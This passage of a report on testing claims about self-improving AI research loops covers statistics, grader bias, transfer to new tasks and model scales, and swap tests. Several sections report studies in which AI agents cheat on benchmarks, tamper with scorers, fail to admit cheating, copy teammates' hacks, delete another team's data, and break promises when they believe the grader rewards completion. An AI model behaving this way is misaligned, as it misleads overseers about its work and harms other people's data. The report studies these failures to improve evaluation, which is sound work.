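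The formula treats the 38 cases as independent. If some share a kernel, they provide less information than 38 independent cases would, so the true uncertainty is larger. But all the agents faced the same cases, which could make the comparison more precise than the formula implies. Results for each case would settle this.

It is also unclear what caused the fall. The final agent adds a reminder to every coding prompt that private data will decide the score and that robust solutions are preferable. It also has a rule that penalises candidates whose scores are far from the median of the best ones. Weco replayed this rule over the held-out runs and found that it had never changed which candidate the agent chose, although Noqta presents outlier removal as one of three defences the loop built against hacking. The reminder is a more plausible cause, and engineers could add one to a prompt without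 a self-improvement loop.

### Read the transcripts

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 transcripts of what 22 models wrote, ran and read while working on a cybersecurity benchmark. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from the evaluation's own files. Judging by pass rates alone would have overestimated the models' ability by more than half.

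Asking a model whether it cheated does not replace reading its transcripts. When the AI Security Institute (AISI) questioned models about their attempts to cheat, the models sometimes failed to admit the attempts, and they called the behaviour wrong less than half the time. Some of the models may have misunderstood the rules.

Searching the transcripts for suspicious reasoning will also miss cases. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined two versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training. On tests designed to provoke the behaviour, the models wrote explicitly about what the grader would reward in 30–32% of transcripts, but aimed their final action at satisfying the grader in 39–42%. A check for reward hacking should therefore cover what the agent did as well as the reasons it gave.

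Researchers also can't count on an agent to report that a test is broken. Saponati gave agents a machine-learning project in which the evaluation returned the same number whatever the trained model did. Some agents never noticed, and others tried to fix the problem but ended up hacking the evaluation.

### Use a grader that does not share the bias

Many research outputs, such as a written analysis, have no speed or exact answer to check. A loop that produces them usually relies on a language model as its judge, and researchers may then use another language model for the audit. Chen and colleagues worked out what happens if the two graders share a bias. Let *b* be the number of points that the development judge's bias adds to a system's score, and let λ be the fraction of that bias that the audit grader shares. If the audit has no other systematic error, it overstates the true gain by

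λ × (*b* of the final system − *b* of the initial system)

Suppose a loop improves an agent that writes research reports, and its judge overrates long, confident prose. The true quality of the reports rises from 50 to 53 points. Over the same rounds, the agent learns to write longer, more confident reports, so the judge's bias grows from 4 points to 14. A second model then audits the agent's reports on tasks the loop never used, but this model shares 60% of the judge's bias.

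| | Initial system | Final system | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 50 | 53 | 3 |
| Development judge's bias | 4 | 14 | 10 |
| Development score | 54 | 67 | 13 |
| Audit score | 52.4 | 61.4 | 9 |

The audit reports a gain of 9 points when the true gain is 3, an overstatement of 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. Using new tasks did not reduce the overstatement, because the error lies in the grader. The overstatement depends on how much the bias *grows*, and a loop that keeps selecting for the judge's approval tends to make it grow. If each of 20 accepted changes adds at least half a point of bias, the audit will overstate the gain by at least 6 points.

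Choosing a judge from another company does not guarantee a low λ. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model trained against its own judge. The judge accepted more and more of the model's answers, but their accuracy against hidden correct answers did not change. Judges from other model families accepted the same kinds of wrong answer.

To estimate λ, researchers need a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's bias, such as a program that checks the claimed property, a panel of experts or a fixed set of labelled answers. In the example, experts would find the gain of 3 points. Comparing this with the other two gains gives λ = (9 − 3)/(13 − 3) = 0.6. Such references are easiest to find for code and mathematics and hardest for open-ended research, where people need them most.

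Some loops also change their own judge, so scores from different rounds are no longer on the same scale. If the judge from round 1 gives a report 60 points and the judge from round 10 gives the same report 70, a curve that rises from 60 to 72 contains at most two points of progress. Researchers can put the first and last systems on one scale by scoring both with the same judge, preferably not the last one, which developed alongside the final system and may favour it. They can also test each new judge against a fixed external reference before the loop adopts it. Chen and colleagues warn that this makes the judges comparable with one another, but not the outputs they grade.

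Changing the measure can still be the right decision. A-Evo Lab reports that its automated research loop detected that its proxy had become misleading, then produced a result that lowered the proxy but improved an external target. Without the external target, nobody could have distinguished this from a loop lowering its own standards.

### Repair the test and rerun

Repairing a faulty test changes how solutions are graded, so the old scores must be discarded. For example, on one of AIDE²'s tasks, a single failed test case crashed the scoring of all the others. The final agent includes a patch that prevents this, and Srikanth and colleagues point out that AIDE² repaired the evaluation when it could have exploited it. But the patch could also have raised the agent's grade on that task without improving any of its solutions. Weco would have to regrade the starting agent with the repaired script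 to find out how much of the rise from 0.703 to 0.778 came from the repair. The gains on outside benchmarks don't depend on that script.

Deleting the hacked result is usually not enough, because later versions may have inherited the trick or learned from it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how cheating spreads among agents that can see one another's work, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any earlier work to copy. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

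The habit also carried over to new problems with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had seen only an empty record. Many self-improvement loops show the improver a history of earlier attempts, including rejected ones. If Vaid's result holds for these loops, a rerun on the repaired test should start from a version that predates the hack, with a clean history and agents that have no memory of the hack.

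### How often current models cheat

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios of ordinary work. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using. The table combines rates from the tracker with those InternetUA reported from the same test.

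| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These rates depend heavily on the test. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that in AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. With 475 runs per model, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so the three OpenAI models show no clear trend. The newer OpenAI models have much lower rates in Gray Swan's test, but the tasks and the definition of cheating differ, so the two sets of figures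 cannot show how much of the drop is real.

Even a very low rate of cheating can be a problem in a loop that keeps the highest-scoring run, because that run may be one of the few that contain a hack. If each proposal had an independent 0.8% chance of containing a hack, there would be a 55% chance of at least one hack in 100 proposals. At 4.1% per proposal, that chance would be 98%. A research task may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios, and some hacks would score too low for the loop to keep them.

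### When training favours the grader

A model may have a low cheating rate because it pursues the task as its users intended, or because it expects the grader to punish cheating. These two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what people want. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

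The team trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents never told the models how to behave, so a difference in behaviour would show how much the model's choices depend on what it has learned the grader rewards. The team didn't put the grader's preference in the instructions because a model that reads it there may recognise a test and change its behaviour.

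One task forced o3 to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided more with the grader on points of style, though the strength of the trend varied.

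These versions came from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that the public used or the models of December 2026. But they suggest why the problem may return. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, can strengthen the tendency to do what the grader prefers as a side effect of making the model more capable. Teaching a model to hack strengthens this tendency further. In gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, such training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

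### Whether developers can engineer hacking away

There is good evidence that developers can greatly reduce hacking. The differences between models in Gray Swan's test are too large to explain by the nature of optimisation alone. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes AISI's similar conclusion that training techniques "substantially" shape cheating, along with raw capability. Instructions also help. In Kouremetis's study, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% with the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure.

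But the same prompt increased cheating in four models, and some of the remaining cheating moved from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure. Anthropic's agents continued to find hacks after the company removed the labels and moved scoring to a remote server. Each repair closes a known gap, but a loop that searches hard enough may find another. A model that aims to satisfy the grader could behave well in every test it recognises and still exploit a scoring error nobody has noticed.

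Better training and better tests therefore reduce the number of hacks but don't make any particular result trustworthy. For a claim about self-improvement, how often the developer's models cheat on average matters less than whether the version the loop selected relied on cheating. Someone can check a kernel by timing it in a real training run. A new research method takes longer to check because it may be used on a larger model or a different problem than the one the loop developed it on.

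## Test whether the gains carry over to other tasks, models and scales

A gain that doesn't come from luck or reward hacking can still be useless outside the setting where a loop found it. A training method may exploit a quirk of one dataset, and a harness may make up for a weakness that only one model has. How far a gain has to transfer depends on the claim. A faster kernel only has to work where engineers will use it. But to support a claim that AI is speeding up AI research, gains have to carry over to the large models that developers train.

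The tests form a rough ladder, with the easiest at the top of this table.

| What changes | Failure the test exposes | Claim that needs the test |
|---|---|---|
| From public to private data within one task | The solution fits only the examples the agent could see | The agent solved this task |
| To new tasks of the same kind | The loop tuned the agent to its own list of tasks | The agent is better at this kind of work |
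| To a new domain | The agent learned rules that hold only in one field | The agent is a better researcher in general |
| To a different underlying model | The harness makes up for one model's weaknesses | The harness will still help the next model |
| From small experiments to full-scale training | The gain shrinks or reverses in larger models | The finding will improve leading models |
| Into production | The method is too fragile or complicated to use, or speeds up only a small part of the work | AI has made development faster or cheaper |

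### From visible data to new tasks

Testing on private data can easily expose a bad solution. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents redesign a small neural network on a fixed training budget. The researchers had trained one version of their agent to seek steady gains in a proxy score. That version made a bold change to the network and its proxy score rose quickly, but the design failed the final evaluation. The version without this training kept to the benchmark's intended design and scored 0.809 on the same evaluation.

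However, private data can share the quirks of the public data. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes this problem in Anthropic's study of whether a weak model can supervise a strong one. On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor. The test problems came from a different source than the training problems, but methods that exploited such patterns still did well on them. To catch this trick, the researchers would have needed problems whose most common answer is wrong.

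The best evidence on new tasks comes from AIDE², Weco's self-rewriting agent, which Srikanth and colleagues tested on four outside benchmarks. ALE-Bench has optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench has machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench has research problems in areas such as privacy and robustness. WeatherBench 2 covers weather forecasting, a domain the loop had never used. The table gives each average score with its standard error.

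| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench (%) | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Version 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Version 85 (final) | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

On the first three benchmarks, the final agent beat the starting agent by more than three standard errors of the difference. That is strong evidence that the loop did more than tune the agent to Weco's own tasks.

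The evidence that gains carry over is weaker for the later part of the run. Between versions 47 and 85, the loop accepted two more rewrites and its development score kept rising, but only ALE-Bench shows a clear further gain, of 77 points or 2.8 standard errors. The changes on the other three benchmarks are within the noise, and two are slightly negative. Srikanth and colleagues expected some unevenness because the loop selects on an average over very different tasks. The development score can therefore keep rising after gains stop carrying over.

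The final agent's lead over the human-built agent also depends on the benchmark. It is 279 points on ALE-Bench, but the human-built agent did no better there than the starting agent. On MLE-Bench the lead is about one standard error, and on FML-Bench the two agents score almost the same.

### From one domain to another

In the weather test, the agents had to improve the program that calculates the physics of the atmosphere, and Weco measured how much more accurate the forecasts became. The evolved agents, versions 47 and 85, found the same family of changes in all six of their runs. The starting agent and the human-built agent each reached a comparable solution in at most one run out of three. The evolved agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a different model from the one in the inner loop, so their greater reliability carried over to a new task and a new model at once. But this is a single task,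 so it is weak evidence about other sciences.

Design changes can also transfer between domains. In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026), an agent redesigned small models of ordinary language and of molecules written as strings of text. The search took a different path in each domain, yet the architectural changes it found worked in both. For the molecules, though, an agent that only tuned settings such as the learning rate did better than one that changed the architecture, probably because the standard architecture was already good enough for such short and regular strings. All the models had about 8.6 million parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts in training, whereas leading models have many billions.

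A broader test found that gains did not carry over reliably to new tasks. *RecurSciBench* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) let four self-improving systems learn from scientific tasks, froze them, and compared them with their initial versions on 20 new modelling tasks in physics, chemistry, life sciences, and earth and space sciences. Each system learned separately from six sets of tasks, which gave 24 evolved versions. All used the same language model with fixed weights. A solution as good as the reference solution scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

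The overall changes ranged from −3.34% to +2.62%, and half were negative. Every evolved version did worse than its initial version on at least eight of the 20 tasks. One gained 2.24% overall despite doing worse on 12 tasks, because a few large gains outweighed the losses.

Noise could produce most of these figures, even though they look like evidence of harm. If learning had changed nothing, about ten of the 20 tasks would still come out worse by chance. Across all the evolved versions, 225 task scores rose and 253 fell, a nearly even split. The EvoScientist system improved in all six cases, by 1.2% on average, but all six comparisons share one initial score with a standard error of about 1.1%. If that score were one standard error too low, nearly all of the average gain would disappear.

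The individual cases are more informative because they show how a sensible lesson can fail on a new task. The HyperAgents system learned to submit the simplest candidate when several had nearly tied validation scores, which guards against overfitting. One new task was to predict the carbon dioxide exchanged between land and air in 2018 from weather data, with three earlier years for training. With only three years of data, the validation scores were so imprecise that a historical average, which ignores the weather, counted as tied with the best model. Two of the three runs submitted this average, and the third mixed it with a better model. All three scored below every run of the initial system.

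EvoScientist learned to write a separate program to check its numbers before submitting them. It did so in 38 of 60 test runs, up from two of 60. In a task on crack growth, the check uncovered a bug, and the corrected run beat all the initial runs. In a task on infrared spectra, the evolved system checked its work every time but still scored below all the initial runs, because it had chosen a poor model and the check could not detect that.

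The difference from AIDE² may be partly due to the amount of search. HyperAgents produced only four new versions in each learning run, compared with 99 proposals in AIDE²'s main run, and EvoScientist received no scores on the tasks it learned from. Xu and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that learning from experience does not transfer automatically, but their evidence about what a long loop with good measurement can do is weak.

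### To a different underlying model

Srikanth and colleagues also ran the starting and final harnesses with Gemini 3 Flash (the cheap model from the inner loop), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with a budget of $20 per run. On ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with the final harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 with the starting harness. The difference is about 1.9 standard errors.

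Part of the difference between the harnesses comes from prompt length. The old harness put the full history of earlier attempts into every prompt, and in 48 of its 300 runs on ALE-Bench the prompt grew too long for the model to read. Those runs ended early, and Weco scored the best solution found so far. The evolved harness writes a short summary instead, which made its prompts about 50 times smaller by the end of a run. A shorter prompt helps any model on a fixed budget, so it makes sense that this gain transferred. But an engineer could also have cut the old harness's history to fit. Running the starting agent with only that fix would show how much the other rewrites contributed.

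The gains on MLE-Bench were smaller. Claude Fable 5, the strongest model there, scored within one standard error of its old result. Perhaps a strong model needs less help from its harness, or perhaps Fable 5 was already close to the best score the benchmark allows. The first explanation would be a serious problem for a self-improvement loop, because if a harness mostly makes up for weaknesses that the next model won't have, each new model will erase some of the loop's progress. Developers can check this by running the old and new harnesses with every new model.

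### From small experiments to large models

Most automated research takes place on small models because each experiment needs little compute. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the weak supervisor had half a billion parameters and the strong model had four billion. The best method, which had closed 97% of the performance gap on chat preferences, closed 94% in mathematics and 47% in coding, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The second method closed 75% in mathematics but made the coding results worse. It relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

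The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of judgements about which chat answers were more helpful. The method estimates the probability that each of the weak supervisor's labels is wrong, based partly on which answer the strong model already prefers. It then trains the strong model on the corrected labels and repeats the process. The best configuration gained half a point on held-out data, which was within the noise. Sonnet 4's initial preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels.

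This trial showed that one good method failed in one form, but not whether the best method would have worked. Wen and colleagues describe the method as one of the agents' top ones, although Anthropic calls it their "most effective", and they report that it had closed 78% of the gap in the small experiment, not 97%. They also read the model's preferences in only one way, by making it choose between A and B in a single token (a short piece of text). They suspect that letting the model reason first might have worked better.

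A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), had more success with larger models. Agents were given ten problems to reduce, such as deception and sycophancy, in models with about two to seven billion parameters. They optimised three to five benchmarks for each problem, and their score fell to zero if any benchmark failed to improve. The top method for each problem also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains persisted in models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the results did not generalise, which suggests that using a variety of benchmarks during the search helps the gains transfer.

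In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This shows that agents can do useful research directly on a production-grade model. It doesn't show that small-scale findings transfer to larger models, because the agent searched on the large model. The 65% is also the best of many attempts on the audit the agent was optimising for, so it probably includes some luck.

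*Athanor* (2026) reports a similar success on a smaller model. Its agents took a base model through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, and matched the vendor's release on a held-out set of tests. But much of the public training data they used came originally from stronger models. A company training the strongest model has no stronger model to supply such data, so the result may not carry over.

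### Why a gain can vanish at scale

A setting that helps a small model may hurt a larger one. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that moved from an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters to one with 22 million. Turning off mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images, raised the small model's accuracy by 0.68 percentage points, but turning it on raised the larger model's accuracy by 0.77 points. The number of image classes had also grown from 10 to 100, so model size may not be the only cause. The agent carried the old settings over and rechecked them only after a person prompted it.

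Other gains shrink gradually as models grow. An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training, and many new ones are claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen and Hall (2025) compared ten optimizers at four model sizes and tuned each one carefully. The best family was 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Many earlier claims were exaggerated because AdamW had been poorly tuned. Wen and Hall also found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse late in training, so researchers who stop a comparison early can choose the wrong one.

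Gains do not always shrink with scale. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), one group of optimizers lost its advantage as the model grew, but two others, AdEMAMix and MARS, did best at the larger scale, 720 million parameters. Small experiments can also miss good ideas. Wen and colleagues note that methods based on reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small models but might work on more capable ones. A loop that filters every idea through a small model will reject such methods before anyone tries them at scale.

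### Predict the next size before running it

Researchers can measure a training method's gain as the factor *g* by which the standard method would need more computing power to match it. A model's loss is its prediction error, and part of it falls as training compute *C* grows. Say this part equals *A*·*C*^(−α) under the standard method and *B*·*C*^(−β) under the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives

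*g* = (*A*/*B*)^(1/α) × *C*^((β − α)/α)

The gain is the same at every scale if β equals α, but if β is even slightly smaller, the gain shrinks as *C* grows and eventually becomes a loss. An experiment at a single scale measures *g* but cannot show how it changes with scale.

Two sizes are not enough either, because different curves fit the speedups of 1.4 and 1.1 equally well. *g* itself could fall by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in model size, in which case it would eventually drop below 1 and become a slowdown. Or only the advantage, *g* − 1, could fall by a constant factor, in which case *g* would always stay above 1.

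| Model size (billions of parameters) | Speedup if *g* shrinks steadily | Speedup if *g* − 1 shrinks steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (measured) | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 0.35 | 1.24 | 1.20 |
| 1.2 (measured) | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 1.05 |
| 12 | 0.88 | 1.03 |

At 12 billion parameters, one curve predicts a small benefit and the other a substantial slowdown. These projections only illustrate the method, since the published speedups are rounded and real gains may follow neither curve. But they show that the most useful experiment would be a run at 4 billion parameters, which would test whether the optimizer still helps at all at that scale. A run at 0.35 billion would do little to determine which curve fits better.

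A sound test therefore measures the gain at three or more sizes, with both methods tuned equally well and trained to the end. The researchers then fit a curve to the results, write down the gain it predicts at the next size, with a margin of error, and train models of that size to check. If the result falls outside the margin, they need a new curve before they spend money on a larger run. If it falls inside, they have some reason to trust the curve one step further, though a jump from 4 billion parameters to several hundred billion would still be risky.

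### Into production

Some AI-made improvements have been used in production. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which Gemini models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the best ones become the basis for new proposals. *AlphaEvolve* (May 2025) reported that one of the system's scheduling rules had run in Google's data centres for over a year and was recovering 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. The paper also reported that the system had made an important kernel for training Gemini 23% faster.

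The improvement to that kernel worked in real training, but it shortened Gemini's training by only 1% because, by Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of the training time.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes wider use a year later. Google now regularly uses the system in designing its AI chips. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for managing cached data, work that had previously taken people months. It also cut unnecessary writing of data in the Spanner database by 20%. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Meta's own system, *KernelEvolve* (2025), produced kernels that ran 1.5 to 2 times faster on production workloads.

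These systems reached production without anyone first showing that their gains carry over to new domains or larger models. That wasn't necessary because the systems optimised code for the setting where engineers would use it, and the benefit was easy to measure there. It is harder to develop a new training method directly at the scale where it will be used, since nobody can afford a hundred full-scale training runs to find one. The published cases are also successes that the companies chose to report, so we can't use them to estimate how often attempts fail.

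A method used in production must meet requirements that benchmark scores don't measure. Google's engineers could read and debug AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule. AIDE²'s final agent is harder to adopt because Srikanth and colleagues don't know which of its components help and which are left over from earlier rewrites. Wen and colleagues add that a method must run efficiently on the available hardware and fit into existing systems.

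### A protocol for testing transfer

Before the loop starts, its developers should write down their claim and choose the hardest test it requires. A company that says its agent writes faster kernels needs to test it on new kernels and in real training, but not on unrelated tasks such as weather forecasting. If the company says that the agent is a better AI researcher, it needs to test the gains in several new domains and on at least one other model. If it claims that the agent's discoveries will improve the next leading model, it also needs to test them on a series of model sizes and predict the result at the next size.

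They should then fix the test tasks, the budget, the number of runs, the smallest gain that would matter and the version they will report. Reporting AIDE²'s version 47 on MLE-Bench and its version 85 on ALE-Bench would present the best results of two different agents as if they came from one. The baseline should receive as much tuning as the new method. Where the budget allows, each test should change one thing at a time, because if the method fails on a new domain with a new model, they can't tell which change caused the failure.

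The report should give the result for every task, including those that got worse. An average can hide the result on the one task a user cares about, but a count of the tasks that got worse can be just as misleading, as the near-even split in RecurSciBench shows. A useful control is to do two sets of runs with the unchanged system and count how many tasks appear to get worse in the second.

Detecting a real regression on a single task takes more runs than most studies use. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of size δ at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs roughly

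*n* = 15.7 × σ²/δ²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. If σ is four points, finding a drop of five points takes about ten runs per version. With three runs, only drops of about nine points or more are likely to show up. Even then, one in 20 unchanged tasks will appear to have changed significantly, so researchers should repeat the suspicious ones with fresh runs before they call them regressions.

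Developers should also record the model, data and scale used to test each change they accept, as *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* recommends, and retest the most important changes when the model, data or scale is different. If a change helps in some settings and hurts in others, they can use it only where it helps. For example, they could apply HyperAgents' preference for simple models only when there are enough validation data to tell the candidates apart.

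## Test whether the improved system is better at making improvements

AIDE²'s gains carried over to new tasks and models, but a fixed outer agent produced all of them. A loop is recursive if its improvements also make it better at finding further improvements. A rising score can't show this, even if the gains transfer widely.

### Why an ordinary run cannot show it

The system and its improver change together in an ordinary run, so gains can grow merely because the newer system has more room for improvement. Gains can also shrink as the system nears its performance limit, even if the improver is getting better.

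Chen and colleagues prove that no amount of data from such runs solves the problem. Let *s* be everything in the system except its improver *I*, and let *g*(*s*, *I*) be the expected audited gain when *I* works on *s* with a fixed budget. A later improver *I*′ is better at *s* if *g*(*s*, *I*′) > *g*(*s*, *I*). Suppose that *s* determines the improver, so that *I* = φ(*s*). A run then shows only *g*(*s*, φ(*s*)), the gain of one improver for each state. The data would look the same if the improver made no difference, that is, if *g*(*s*, *I*) equalled *g*(*s*, φ(*s*)) for every *I*. Further runs don't help because they pair each state with the same improver again.

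In one example, systems A and B both start with a score of zero. An earlier improver raises A's score by 0.1 on average, and a later improver raises B's by 0.8. Two opposite explanations fit these results equally well, so the 0.7 difference doesn't show that the later improver is better.

| Explanation | Earlier improver on A (observed) | Later improver on B (observed) | Earlier improver on B (not observed) | Later improver on A (not observed) |
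|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the starting system matters | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Only the improver matters | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

If the first explanation is true, changing the improver had no benefit. The equal starting scores don't help us decide which explanation is true, since a single bug that either improver would fix may be making B fail every task.

The proof assumes that each state always comes with the same improver. Real loops can violate this assumption, for example when random changes give two runs the same system but different improvers. But loops that edit their improver only through their own accepted changes nearly satisfy it.

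### How to run a swap test

A swap test fills in the missing combinations. It has five steps:

1. Freeze the starting system by copying everything except the improver, including its code, memory and data. As A and B show, two systems with the same score are not close enough.
2. Choose an earlier and a later improver and restore each one completely. An improver may store what it has learned in code, prompts, a memory or model weights. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends restoring the earlier version of whichever of these holds the knowledge, while the base model and tools stay the same.
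3. Fix the budget, and decide whether both improvers will learn from the same data or collect their own. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), shared data isolates how well they use experience, whereas separate data also brings in how well they gather it.
4. Run each improver several times from the frozen system, with different random seeds.
5. Audit all the successors on tasks that neither improver has used, and subtract the starting system's score. The later improver should achieve a positive gain of its own, because it could also come out ahead by doing less damage.

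Experimenters can easily carry over more than the improver by accident. In a test of the research system SwarmRSI, the inherited research notes contained pieces of solutions. A transfer experiment with HyperAgents, which can rewrite the routine that proposes its changes, moved the task-solving agent along with the improver. Chen and colleagues therefore didn't count either experiment as a swap test.

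A result from one starting system may not hold for others, because an improver that developed alongside a particular system may work well only with that system. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* therefore recommends trying both improvers on several starting systems.

### What a frozen improver shows

*Darwin Gödel Machine* and *HyperAgents* instead compared runs of the loop in which the improver could change with runs in which it stayed fixed. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind for HyperDSH, a system that refines an agent harness. On held-out versions of a task called Combat, the original harness scored 0.751. HyperDSH raised this to 1.207 with a fixed improver and to 1.326 with one that could change.

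In a version of HyperDSH that used a DeepSeek model, the fixed improver achieved about four-fifths of the total gain. The choice of model mattered more than whether the improver could change. Versions with a changing improver scored 1.274 with GPT-5.6 Sol and only 0.941 with Claude Opus 5.5. An agent may also leave the improver as it is, even when it can edit it. In the benchmark's main experiment, HyperAgents could modify its whole code repository but kept no changes to its improver.

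Such a comparison shows whether letting the improver change leads to better results, but it can't replace a swap test. An early change to the improver may lead to a system with more room for improvement. The run with the changing improver will then end with a better system even if its last improver is no better than the original.

### The AIDE² ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues ran a swap test, which they call an "ignition test", on AIDE². They reasoned that a discovered agent should take over the outer loop only if it drives the loop better than the agent that produced it. They therefore compared version 47, the best agent after 50 steps of the main run, with the human-built agent that had driven that run.

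Both arms started with version 47 as the research agent to improve. In one arm, version 47 also proposed the rewrites, and in the other the human-built agent did. Each arm had three independent runs of 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780 with version 47 proposing the rewrites and 0.782 with the human-built agent. The average reached its final range after about 20 steps with version 47 and about 40 with the human-built agent.

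Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive for both the final grades and the speed. They had only three runs per arm, the final grades varied between runs, and noise from the inner loop added to noise from the outer one. A firm answer would require more runs and testing every final agent on outside benchmarks, which they consider too expensive. They conclude only that version 47 was not obviously worse at the job.

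The faster rise is a reason to repeat the test. Both averages ended close to the main run's final grade of 0.778, which may be near the limit of what this setup can reach. If so, a better improver would reach that limit sooner but not finish higher. But with three runs, a single late improvement in the human-built agent's arm could explain much of the difference in speed.

The human-built agent was also a strong baseline, so a tie with it could still be a large improvement over AIDE²'s own starting agent. To measure that improvement, Weco would have to run a third arm with the starting agent in the outer loop.

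### How many runs a swap test needs

In a swap test, one run of the whole loop counts as one observation. The earlier formula for detecting a regression, *n* = 15.7 × σ²/δ², gives the number of runs needed for each improver, where σ is the standard deviation of the final grade between runs and δ is the true difference between the improvers. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. The table assumes that σ is 0.01 and that a 50-step run takes four days, roughly the pace of AIDE²'s main run.

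| True difference in final grade | Runs per improver | Running time for both arms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4 | 32 days |
| 0.01 | 16 | 128 days |
| 0.005 | 63 | 504 days |
| 0.002 | 393 | 8.6 years |

Running the loops in parallel saves time but not money. With three runs per improver, the formula gives a smallest detectable difference of 0.023, but it assumes that σ is known. Researchers who must estimate σ from six runs could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.03, which is 40% of the total rise in AIDE²'s main run.

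More audit tasks give a more precise measurement of each successor, but they don't show how much successors vary from one run to the next, so they can't make up for too few runs.

### Swap tests since September 2026

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest positive result. Its system improves a small language model by generating training data, editing the model's harness and adjusting its weights. A scheduler decides the order of these steps, and another agent revises the scheduler's instructions after each full cycle. The same small model fills all these roles, so no stronger model contributes to the gain.

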